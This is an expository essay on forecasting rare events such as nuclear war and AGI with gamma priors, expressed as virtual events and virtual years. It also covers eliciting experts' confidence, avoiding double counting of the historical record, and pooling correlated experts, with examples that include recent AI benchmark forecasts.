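LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, has already produced a few comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI model would do on the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed on 20 December, reaching the 2030 forecast before the end of 2026.

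The forecasting error is smaller when counted in problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecasts were also closer to the outcome than their median suggests, since a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

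Another question concerned the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the longest by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

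On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast and within 24 minutes of the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year left. Extrapolating the trend would have given a much higher forecast. On METR's original chart, the length of task that models could complete had been doubling about every four months. At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would become more than six by the end of December, but the panel's medians implied only one doubling or slightly more.

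On 20 November 2026, METR revised its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The LEAP question stays open until the end of December, and its answer could depend on which version the institute uses.

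The outcome is uncertain even when the set of tests is fixed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would lift the May result above all three medians. Forecasts of 3 and 3.5 hours therefore differ by less than the measurement error.

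A forecaster who misjudges benchmark scores may still be right about what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete far shorter tasks in real research work than on METR's tests. He adds that the length of tasks models could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's new tests also include work that needs judgement. When models designed evaluations, METR's researchers found none of them useful. Underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore a stronger reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks than to bring forward a date for AGI, which would also have to do the real work.

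### How little one rare event can teach

In 1997, Tetlock also asked his forecasters how likely it was that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a broader event than an exchange between two nuclear states. For the following 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% and the generalists 18%. No one used one in that period, so the specialists scored better.

Twenty-five years without nuclear use provide very little support for the specialists' lower figure over the generalists'. The chance of that outcome was 89% under the specialists' figure and 82% under the generalists', a ratio of 1.09. Someone who started with no preference between the two figures should therefore now favour the specialists' by 52% to 48%. If a state had used a nuclear weapon, the same person should have favoured the generalists' by 62% to 38%. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody can tell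 whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of going 25 years without nuclear use.

Waiting for more data is a slow way to tell which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. It would take about 330 years without a nuclear war for the evidence to favour the second expert by 20 to 1. Specialists and generalists gave nearly the same forecasts for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so there is little difference to test.

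With so little feedback, even forecasters with excellent records can disagree widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites eight such forecasters who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the next month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. Those two estimates cannot both be close to the truth, so a good record on ordinary questions evidently did not prepare all eight for this one. At Carnegie's own workshops in 2024, 36 participants estimated how likely various crises were to escalate, and their answers were unrelated to their area of expertise.

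### The case that skill carries over

Some researchers are more hopeful, citing evidence from forecasting contests. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes a four-year contest that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began in 2011. Volunteers recruited by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers beat the agency's other entrants and professional intelligence analysts. The best 2% became the first superforecasters. Tetlock attributed their success less to knowledge of a subject than to habits of mind, such as taking chance seriously and changing their views when the facts changed. These habits should help with any question, including ones about the distant future.

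The long-range study offers some support. The proliferation specialists were slightly ahead at five years, further ahead at 25, and the most consistent in how they extended a risk over time. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving past accuracy no weight would require certainty that some break had made the past irrelevant. They also fitted a curve to the specialists' errors, extended it, and found that the specialists' forecasts should still beat constant guesses of 50% a century ahead. This last argument is weak because the curve rests on three horizons, and because even someone who always says "no change" beats constant guesses of 50% as long as fewer than a quarter of the events happen.

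However, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that tournament questions are unusually clear and narrow, so success with them may not transfer to messier problems. The 2022 tournament also gives reason to doubt that good habits of mind are enough, since superforecasters did markedly worse than the experts on AI.

Whether later forecasts will be as accurate as the earlier ones depends largely on whether the causes that made the earlier ones right keep operating. A country's chance of building a nuclear bomb depends on whether it has a weapons programme, feels threatened and lacks protective allies. These conditions can last for decades, so someone who understood them in 1997 lost that advantage only slowly. For AGI, no one yet knows whether the causes of progress in the 2020s, such as spending on computing power, will still matter in the 2040s.

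The evidence for combining forecasts is stronger than the evidence for picking out the best forecaster. Taking the median improved accuracy considerably in the 2022 tournament. In Tetlock's data, pooling helped most at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method. Neither result shows how many virtual events a panel's answer is worth, but both studies are evidence against a large number. On proliferation, where expertise helped most, the forecasters' 25-year average was still 50% higher than the actual frequency. By comparison, a prior worth 100 virtual events (α = 100) assumes the rate is known to within about 10%.

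## Converting a probability into virtual events and virtual years

Experts usually forecast the chance of an event over a period, such as a 30% chance of nuclear war within 100 years. They seldom give a yearly rate, and almost never a number of virtual events. To convert the expert's probability into a gamma prior, an analyst needs to know how the chance of an event within H years depends on α, the number of virtual events, and β, the number of virtual years.

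If he knew the yearly rate λ, the chance of H years without an event would be e^(−λH). He doesn't know it, so he averages this chance over the prior, weighting each rate by its density:

∫ e^(−λH) × [β^α / Γ(α)] × λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ) dλ

The term in square brackets is the constant that makes the prior's total probability 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(β+H)λ), so the integral has the shape of another gamma density, with β + H in place of β. Without its constant, that density adds up to Γ(α)/(β + H)^α. The gamma functions cancel, which leaves

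chance of no event in H years = (β / (β + H))^α

*Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (Cooney and White, 2023) gives the same formula for the lifetime of an object whose failure rate is uncertain. Statisticians call it the Lomax distribution.

### One answer fits many priors

The expert's 30% means that (β/(β + 100))^α must equal 0.7. That is one equation with two unknowns. For any α the analyst likes, he can find a β that works:

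β = 100 / (0.7^(−1/α) − 1)

Bousquet has an equivalent equation for machine parts. There, an expert's risk of a breakdown before a given date determines the scale of the prior only after the analyst has chosen m, the size of the virtual sample. Three choices of α show how much this leaves open:

| Virtual events (α) | Virtual years (β) | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next 100 years | Chance in the next 100 years, asked again after 50 quiet years |
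|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 233 | 0.43% | 30% | 26% |
| 10 | 2,754 | 0.36% | 30% | 29.6% |

Suppose two experts both write "30%" on a questionnaire, and the next 50 years pass without war. The expert with α = 0.1 thought the rate was probably tiny but could be very high. A very high rate would probably have brought war soon, so the 50 years reassure her a great deal. The expert with α = 10 was fairly sure of the rate and learns almost nothing from them. Only years after the experts answered count as new evidence, because they already knew about the earlier ones.

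Converting a long forecast into a short one can introduce a large error (see the column for the next year). Spreading the 30% evenly over the century gives about 0.36% a year, which is right for the confident expert but too low by a factor of eight for the uncertain one.

### A yearly credence is not a coin's bias

The opposite conversion, from one year to a century, goes wrong more often. Someone who gives nuclear war a 5% chance next year may raise 0.95 to the 100th power and conclude that the world has a 0.6% chance of avoiding one for a century. This calculation is correct for a coin known to land heads 5% of the time, but for a forecast it assumes that the forecaster would still say 5% after 99 years without a nuclear war.

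Suppose instead that her 5% comes from one virtual event in 20 virtual years. She still agrees with the coin-flipper about next year, but she gives a century without war a 20/120, or 17%, chance, which is 28 times the coin-flipper's figure. After 40 quiet years, her estimate for the next year drops to 1 in 60, or 1.7%.

The same error occurs without a gamma distribution. The expert who was torn between yearly chances of 2% and 0.2% started with an average of 1.1%. Compounding that average gives a 67% chance of war within 100 years. But the chance is 87% if the rate is 2% and 18% if it is 0.2%, so her forecast should be 52%, halfway between them. Compounding an average rate always overstates the long-run risk when the rate is uncertain, because the worlds that go decades without a war are mostly the ones where the rate was low.

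The gap is smaller with less alarming inputs, but still large enough to matter. One virtual event and no virtual years, combined with the 77 years without nuclear war since 1949, give a rate of 1.3% a year. Compounding that rate gives a 73% chance of nuclear war in the next century, while the survival formula gives 56%.

*Heckerthoughts* (Heckerman, 2023) explains the connection between beliefs and frequencies with a thumbtack, which is a better comparison here than a coin. A thrown thumbtack lands either point up or tilted on its edge, and someone throwing it for the first time doesn't know how often it will do each. She might give even odds for the first throw and still change her mind after ten throws with the same result. She wouldn't change her mind about a coin she knows is fair, because her prior has all its weight on one value, which corresponds to a very large α in a gamma prior.

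### Why the weight is α

One objection to measuring a prior's information by β, the length of the virtual record, is that β's value depends on the unit of time. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) points out that β has the dimension of a time, so 100 virtual years are also 1,200 virtual months. The number of virtual events is the same in either unit.

A deeper reason is that years are informative about a rate only to the extent that events could have been expected in them, and the expected number of events in β years, at the prior's mean rate, is α. For example, two experts might both have 100 virtual years, one with a single virtual event and the other with ten. Their estimates would be 1% and 10% a year, and 50 quiet years would lower each by a third. But the first expert would have given those quiet years a 67% chance, and the second only 1.7%. It therefore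 takes a much less likely outcome, by the expert's own estimate, to lower the second estimate by the same proportion.

A prior's effective sample size is the number of observations it is worth. For a gamma prior, this can be either α or β, depending on the data. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, use the second parameter, β, for Poisson counts, where it is the number of patients or years the prior stands in for. When the data are lifetimes and some objects are still working at the end, they note that the effective size is a number of events. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) also lists the first parameter, α, for a gamma prior with lifetime data. Waiting for a first nuclear war is a lifetime problem with one object, which is still working, so the relevant size is α.

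Bousquet's power-plant example has this structure. His record covers 18 devices, of which ten had failed and eight had stopped being observed for other reasons. He calculated that the operator's opinion was worth 3.36 virtual failures and the vendor's 2.5. He reported these as 34% and 25% of the real data, dividing by the ten failures rather than the 18 devices.

When α is small, the prior's effective sample size depends heavily on how it is defined. Neuenschwander and colleagues compare several definitions, and for a gamma prior on the rate behind a set of lifetimes, three of them give α + 1, α and α − 1. The difference is negligible at α = 100, but at α = 1 the prior counts as two events, one event or none. They favour the definition that gives α − 1 because it alone passed their test, which requires a planned sample of N to add N, on average, to the prior's effective sample size, whatever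 the prior's shape. The size also depends on the choice of parameter. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior* gives it as α for a rate but α − 2 for the average waiting time. Forecasters of unprecedented events will often work near α = 1, so they do better to report α and β than an effective sample size without its definition.

### Asking for the second number

Software can do the arithmetic once the expert has supplied two suitable numbers. *bayprior* (2026), a package for the R language, fits gamma and five other kinds of prior, either from a mean and a standard deviation or from several points on the distribution. Its documentation has an expert who expects 35% of patients to respond to a treatment, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The package turns this into a beta prior with parameters 7.6 and 14.1, or about 22 virtual patients. For a gamma prior the conversion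 is

α = (mean / standard deviation)², β = mean / (standard deviation)²

A doctor may have a sense of how much response rates vary. For the yearly rate of nuclear war, most methods infer α from answers to questions about events that might happen.

Percy, writing in 2004 about reliability, asked the expert for tertiles. These are two dates that divide the future into three periods, each with a one-third chance of containing the event. The dates give two equations, which the analyst can solve for α and β.

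Cooney and White show why this works poorly. They plot the tertiles for four priors with the same median and very different weights. If the median wait is 100 years, the survival formula gives these dates:

| Virtual events (α) | One-third chance by | Two-thirds chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 200 years |
| 10 | 58 years | 162 years |
| 25 | 58 years | 160 years |
| 100 | 58 years | 159 years |

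An expert who changes her second date from 162 years to 159 multiplies the weight of her opinion by ten, and she has no way of noticing. Heckerman doubts that most people can tell a belief of 0.601 from one of 0.599. He adds that this seldom matters because such small differences usually don't affect decisions, but here the analyst uses the small difference to set the weight. Mikkola and colleagues describe the general task of recovering a prior from predictions as ill-posed, meaning that the answer may not be stable without extra assumptions.

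Some pairs of dates fit no gamma prior. With a median of 100 years, the second date can't be earlier than about 158, the value for a rate known exactly. An expert who names 140 expects the hazard to rise, which a constant-rate model can't reproduce however confident the prior. Many forecasts of AGI have this shape, and forcing a constant-hazard model onto them can only increase α. Bousquet's two experts both expected the device to wear out with age. When he replaced his model of ageing with a constant hazard, the vendor's unchanged opinion went from 2.5 virtual failures to 6.7, and the operator's, also unchanged, went from 3.36 to more than 200.

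Overconfidence is also a reason to use fewer virtual events. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts' 95% intervals have contained the truth as little as 65% of the time. If an expert's 95% range for a rate is really a 65% range, and her uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the standard deviation should be 2.1 times as large. The number of virtual events, α, is inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the analyst should divide it by more than four.

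**Certainty about a proportion.** In 1996, Bedrick and colleagues proposed data augmentation priors, which also treat an opinion as virtual observations. To find how many, the analyst asks the expert how certain she is about a proportion. For example, he might ask how sure she is that more than 90% of pumps will last ten years. Cooney and White show that two such answers, for two different times, determine both the average lifetime and α. One answer is enough if the analyst sets α himself.

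The expert would have to imagine many worlds like ours and consider what proportion get through the century without a nuclear war. She has already put the overall chance of war at 30%. The analyst then asks how sure she is that more than 90% of these worlds would escape it. Her answer should be 59% if α is 0.1, 22% if α is 1, and less than 0.1% if α is 10. These answers are far enough apart that a rough reply will do. But a collection of worlds is much harder to picture than a warehouse of pumps, and an expert could reasonably object that she has no idea what the proportion means.

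The statistician Robert Winkler compared several ways of eliciting a beta prior in 1967. Mikkola and colleagues describe two methods from this period. In the method of equivalent prior samples, the expert gives an average and says how large a sample would be equivalent to her knowledge. In the method of hypothetical future samples, she gives an average, then says what it would be after she saw results invented by the analyst.

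The second method suits long forecasts. The analyst can ask the 30% expert what probability of nuclear war she would give for the following century if the next 50 years passed without one. An answer of 20% implies an α of about 0.32, 25% implies 0.75, 28% implies 2.1 and 29% implies 4.3. The method therefore distinguishes quite well between light priors but badly between heavy ones. This is tolerable for forecasts made over the next half-century, because an expert who answers 28% or 29% will barely change her forecast anyway.

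*Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) recommends trying invented data that would surprise the expert as well as data she expects. Here, the surprise would be a war soon after she answers. An immediate war multiplies the estimated rate by 1 + 1/α, which is 11 if α is 0.1, 2 if α is 1, and 1.1 if α is 10, so it separates these three priors faster than any run of quiet years would.

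She may not be able to answer sensibly. Falconer and colleagues discuss a company that wants to know the chance of its security system failing. They expect a single breach to change the prior only slightly, but that is true only if the prior is heavy, since one breach would change a light prior a lot. A harder problem, which they also raise, is that the company would change the system after a breach, so the old prior would no longer describe it. A nuclear war would change the world at least as much. The question doesn't apply to AGI, which can arrive for the first time only once.

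Some evidence supports using invented records. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* compared a method based on I. J. Good's idea of imaginary results with one by Chaloner and Duncan that asks for the most likely number of successes. The imaginary-results method appeared less sensitive to mistakes in the answers. The comparison simulated these mistakes with a mathematical model, so it can't show whether real experts find the two methods' questions equally hard.

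Experts could also choose among pictures instead of stating numbers. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites work by Casement and Kahle in which experts choose among graphs of hypothetical future samples, and a program infers the prior from their choices. For a rare event, most graphs would show a century with no events, so an analyst would probably have to display the dates of first events over a much longer period.

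All these methods measure how firmly the expert holds her view, not whether her confidence is justified. An analyst who doubts that it is can treat her forecast as a noisy observation instead of adopting it as his prior. Counting analogues does not avoid the problem either. Neuenschwander and colleagues discuss clinical trials that borrow data on placebo patients from earlier trials, and warn that the prior must be worth fewer patients than the earlier trials contained, because trials differ from one another by an unknown amount. Twenty past wars between great powers would likewise be worth fewer than 20 virtual nuclear wars, and nobody knows how many fewer.

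### Setting α to 1 by convention

Because of these difficulties, many analysts simply choose a number. Bousquet mentions a proposal to give the prior in a common kind of regression the weight of one observation by default. In his work on AGI, Tom Davidson mostly uses one virtual success for convenience. Sevilla and Erdil report his argument that many choices give similar results as long as the chance of success on the first trial is small, though they would like a more rigorous treatment.

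How small the mean rate must be for the convention to do little harm depends on the horizon. With a mean rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of an event within a century is 6.7% for α = 0.1, 9.1% for α = 1 and 9.5% for α = 10, so the convention does little harm. With a mean rate of 1% a year, the corresponding chances are 21%, 50% and 61%.

Laplace's rule makes the same choice of α, and it makes a choice of β that is easy to overlook. After N quiet trials, the rule gives the next trial a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) of being quiet too. For M more quiet trials, multiply the successive chances:

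(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + M)/(N + M + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + M + 1)

Everything in between cancels. Now suppose that each trial lasts d years, that the record covers T years and that the forecast covers t. Then N is T/d and M is t/d, and multiplying top and bottom by d gives

(T + d) / (T + d + t)

This is the survival formula with α = 1 and β = d, updated on T quiet years, so Laplace's rule adds one virtual event and virtual time equal to the length of one trial. The seismologist and her colleague disagreed only because she unintentionally added ten virtual years by treating a quiet decade as a single trial, while her colleague, who used yearly trials, added one. For nuclear war, treating the 77 years since 1949 as one trial gives a 33% chance of war in the next 77 years, while yearly trials give 50%.

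As the trials get shorter, d shrinks toward zero, and in the limit this leaves the time-invariant rule, T/(T + t), or 1/(1 + t/T). Removing d matters only when the record is just a few trials long.

Sevilla and Erdil also derive the rule by asking which prior someone should hold who knows only that a rate is above zero. They require that the prior not depend on the unit of time. If f is the prior density of the rate λ and c converts one unit into another, then c × f(cλ) must equal f(λ), so the density must be proportional to 1/λ. This is a gamma prior with both parameters at zero. Its integral is infinite, so it isn't a true probability distribution, but updating it on S events in T years usually produces one. The chance of no event in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−S).

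When S is zero, this expression equals 1, which again gives a forecast of zero risk. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one virtual event. For consistency, they recommend adding it whatever the value of S, so the exponent becomes −(S + 1).

The repair largely determines the forecast for nuclear war, and the argument from units doesn't support it. With no virtual years, the survival formula becomes (T/(T + t))^α, which depends only on the ratio of the two periods and so gives the same answer in months or years for any number of virtual events α. But half a virtual event would give nuclear war a 29% chance in the next 77 years, one would give 50%, and two would give 75%.

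Sevilla and Erdil give two arguments for choosing one virtual event. The first is the limit of Laplace's rule, and the second is a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours short computer programs. They consider only programs that print some number of zeros and then print ones forever, give a program with k zeros a weight proportional to 1/k², and arrive at the same formula. This assumes that the event will eventually happen. Every gamma prior assumes the same, because the probability of no event within H years, (β/(β + H))^α, approaches zero as H grows. An expert who thinks the event may be impossible needs to assign that possibility a separate probability, outside the gamma distribution.

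Assuming one virtual event in zero virtual years also treats every rate as equally likely before any data are observed. A rate between 0 and 1% a year then gets the same weight as one between 50% and 51%, which is why the rule makes low rates look unlikely.

A virtual event affects the forecast even when the record contains real ones. Sevilla and Erdil use the example of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. There had been three since February 2010, but they leave out the first because a record chosen to start with an earthquake was bound to contain it. (A record of wartime nuclear use that starts at Hiroshima needs the same correction.) Without a virtual event, the remaining two in 12 years give a 38% chance of no such earthquake in the next seven and a half years. Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. Almost all of that difference comes from the virtual event rather than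 the length of the trial, since adding one virtual event to the first calculation changes 38% to 23%.

When the data include the last 14 earthquakes, going back to 1906, the two methods give 44% and 40%, because the real events largely outweigh the virtual one. Quiet years alone can't outweigh the virtual event, since each one adds to β without changing the α the analyst chose.

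## Avoiding double counting of the record and of experts who agree

A year without the event should add to β only if the expert didn't know about it when she answered. Suppose that in 2026 an expert gives nuclear war a 30% chance in the next 100 years, and an analyst encodes this as 1 virtual event in 233 virtual years. If he then adds the 77 years without such a war since 1949, β becomes 310 and her 30% falls to 100/410, or 24%. (Counting 81 years from 1945 also gives 24%.) But he has no new evidence since her answer. She already knew that there had been no nuclear war, and would presumably have given a higher figure if there had been one.

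### Years the expert already knows about

The size of this error depends on the prior weight. The three experts below all forecast 30%. The last column shows what each would have had to forecast in 1949, for the century starting then, to reach 30% today after updating on 77 years without the event.

| Virtual events (α) | Forecast after wrongly adding the 77 known years | Forecast in 1949 that leads to 30% today |
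|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | None |
| 1 | 24% | 39% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% |

The simplest remedy is to write down the date of the elicitation and update only on what happens afterwards. If 2027 passes without a nuclear war, β rises from 233 to 234 and the forecast for the following century falls to 29.9%.

Another way to avoid double counting is to subtract the known years from β, which leaves 156, and then add them back as data. This returns the forecast to 30%, but it is a useful check on the prior. For the expert with α = 0.1, β is only 2.9, so subtracting 77 makes it negative, as it does for any α below about 0.43. Such an expert can't have reached 30% by treating all 77 years as evidence about a constant rate. She may think the world has changed so much that the early years are irrelevant, or the analyst may have misjudged α. Subtraction also assumes that she gave the whole record its full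 weight, but she may have considered only the years since the Cold War.

The analyst could also ask the expert what probability she would have given in 1949, so that all 77 years count as new evidence. This is hard because she would have to set aside much more than the outcome. Most of what she knows about how a nuclear war could start, and about why leaders have held back, comes from those years. If she remembers that deterrence held when she answers, her prior already includes the record, and the analyst counts it twice by adding it again. She can also work out how he will use her answer and choose a 1949 figure that produces the number she wants today.

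He can at least compare her two answers. Suppose she says 50% for the century from 1949, with α = 1, which implies 100 virtual years. Updating on the record lowers her forecast for the next century to 36%, but she has just told him 30%. She may have learned something reassuring from the period besides the absence of war, or her imagined answer may be poor.

Old forecasts avoid double counting the years that came after them, because the forecasters didn't know what would happen. In 1997, Tetlock's proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance of nuclear use within 25 years, which corresponds to 202 virtual years when α = 1. An analyst in 2022 could properly add the 25 years without nuclear use that followed, which lowers the chance for the next 25 years to 9.9%.

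Analysts often combine the record with the opinions of people who know it. An estimate by Rethink Priorities (2019), a research organisation, began with one wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year, counting the 1945 bombings as a single event. It then combined this rate with several sets of forecasts, including those of experts and superforecasters. Experts surveyed in 2008 had put the risk of a nuclear war killing at least a million people at 0.39% a year, and superforecasters in 2018 had put the risk of a fatal nuclear attack by a state at 0.40%. The combined figure was about 1.1% a year, which the organisation called deceptively precise.

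Double counting probably raised the estimate here, since this record contains an event. Rethink Priorities explains that 1945 is a weak guide because the United States was then the only nuclear power and had no retaliation to fear. The forecasters presumably knew this and discounted 1945, so averaging in the raw frequency partly reverses their judgement. Near misses can also be counted twice. The organisation cites a model, based on how often accidents nearly led to war, that puts the median risk of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. An expert who has read about those accidents has already factored them into their forecast.

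One of its sources, a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, was old enough to update. The survey asked experts how likely a nuclear attack was in the ten years to 2014, and the median answer was 20%. With α = 1, that implies a 2.4% chance in the first year, and the 15 years without an attack to 2019 would have lowered the yearly chance to 1.8%.

### Ten experts who all say 30%

Suppose that ten experts each give a 30% chance of war, and the analyst represents each forecast as 1 virtual event in 233 virtual years. Adding these as if they were ten real samples gives 10 events in 2,333 years and a 34% chance of war, which is higher than any of the experts' forecasts. The mean rate is still 0.43% a year, but each expert's prior included a fair chance that the true rate is much lower, and having ten times the data makes that look unlikely. New data also barely change the combined forecast. Another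 50 quiet years would lower it only from 34.3% to 33.7%, whereas a single expert's forecast would fall from 30% to 26%. Averaging the virtual data instead gives 1 event in 233 years, which keeps the chance of war at 30%.

Adding the experts' virtual data is correct if they draw on separate experience. Bousquet adds the virtual failures of the plant operator and the vendor, for a total of 5.86. He considers the two independent because the operator spoke about one particular component and the vendor about mass production. He calls experts dependent if they share virtual data from their past experience, but leaves that case for later work because statisticians still disagree about how to treat it.

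The correction would be easy if the analyst could list what the experts share. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both experts start with this prior, which is equivalent to having already seen one head and one tail. Each then sees a different flip land heads, and so gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Adding their counts gives four heads in six flips, which is still 2/3, because the starting pair is counted twice. Removing one copy leaves three heads in four flips, which gives the correct answer of 3/4. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, subtracts the extra copies of a shared prior in the same way and notes that descriptions of the method often neglect this step.

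The ten nuclear experts share at least the 77-year record, so their combined 2,333 virtual years count it ten times. Removing nine of those copies leaves 10 events in 1,640 years, or a 45% chance of war. That figure is correct only if each expert's virtual event rests on evidence the others don't have. If all their evidence comes from the same books, the analyst has to remove nine tenths of both the virtual years and the virtual events, which brings the chance back to 30%. The right figure depends on how much of the experts' evidence is private, and few of them could say how much is.

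### How many independent experts a panel is worth

A common shortcut is to describe the overlap by a single number, ρ, the correlation between two experts' errors. If each estimate has error variance v, the average of n equally correlated estimates has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

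m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) credits the formula to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. In the paper's model, ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from a common source.

Ten experts at ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. Recruiting more experts hardly helps, because m can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such upper bounds tend to be "remarkably low". If each expert counts as one virtual event, the ten together should therefore get an α of about 1.8. To keep their forecast at 30%, the analyst solves for β again and gets 461 virtual years.

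Estimates of ρ vary widely. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels whose test questions had known answers and found a mean correlation of 0.39 between experts. At that level, ten experts provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports a mean of 0.60 between judges and cites other studies that found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. At 0.97, ten forecasters provide barely more information than one. However, experts' answers can correlate even when their errors don't. Cooke points out, for example, that every forecast of a volcanic eruption's volume in cubic metres will be a large number.

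The estimate of shared error also depends on which correlation statistic is used. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes when estimating quantities. The ordinary correlation coefficient was 0.83, but a few items of extreme magnitude had inflated it, and measures less sensitive to those items gave 0.64 to 0.67. If the 241 models in Kauk's survey of existential risk shared their errors at the lower level, they would be worth about 1.5 independent models.

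No one can measure ρ for forecasts of nuclear war, because that would take many such forecasts with known outcomes. An analyst has to borrow a value from another field and see how much the result changes as ρ varies. For ten experts, the effective number falls from 3.6 at ρ = 0.2 to 1.2 at ρ = 0.8, a threefold range that is still far below ten.

Including a rough estimate of the correlation between experts is probably better than assuming none. In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) examined all the studies in a Delft University of Technology database. Where experts were correlated, models that allowed for the correlation made better forecasts. Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, groups similar experts before combining their judgements and also corrects for overconfidence. In tests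 on more than twenty studies, his method was better calibrated than Cooke's performance weights but produced less informative distributions.

Agreement alone is weak evidence that a panel is right. Cooke found that a panel's agreement didn't predict its performance. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

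### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Suppose one expert gives nuclear war a 1% chance in the next century and another gives it 10%. The linear pool averages the two probabilities, which gives 5.5%. The logarithmic pool averages their log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9 have a geometric mean of about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. In either pool, the analyst can give some experts more weight than others, as long as the weights add up to 1.

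Both pools preserve unanimity, meaning that if all the experts say 30%, the result is 30%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that the logarithmic pool is also externally Bayesian and the linear pool is not. A pool is externally Bayesian if the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. Suppose both experts hear news that is ten times as likely if a nuclear war is coming as if it isn't:

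| Pool | Before the news | Experts update, then the analyst pools | Analyst pools, then updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.5% | 31% | 37% |
| Logarithmic | 3.2% | 25% | 25% |

Averaging virtual data is also a logarithmic pool, but of the experts' whole priors. Multiplying the gamma densities, each raised to the power of its weight, averages their parameters. Each quiet year adds one to every expert's β and therefore one to the average, so it again makes no difference whether the analyst pools or updates first. With α = 1, the two experts have 9,900 and 900 virtual years. The average is 5,400, which gives a 1.8% chance of war, compared with 3.2% from a logarithmic pool of their forecasts. A linear pool gives 5.5% whether the analyst averages the priors or the forecasts.

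*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this weakness for two events that can't both happen. An analyst can pool the experts' probabilities for each event and add the results, or pool their probabilities that either event will happen. Only the linear pool guarantees the same answer both ways, and no formula can have both this property and external Bayesianity. Lindley thought such tests were irrelevant, since a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

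*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool, using the same example of experts at 1% and 10%. The linear pool is exactly right for someone who thinks one of the experts is correct and has no idea which. For her, it is also an advantage that the pool isn't externally Bayesian. The forecaster who was torn between yearly rates of 2% and 0.2% had, in effect, pooled two experts who were each certain of one rate. After 50 years without the event, her estimate fell from 1.1% to 0.72%. If the two experts had updated before being pooled, neither would have changed their estimate, and their average would still be 1.1% despite the evidence against the higher rate.

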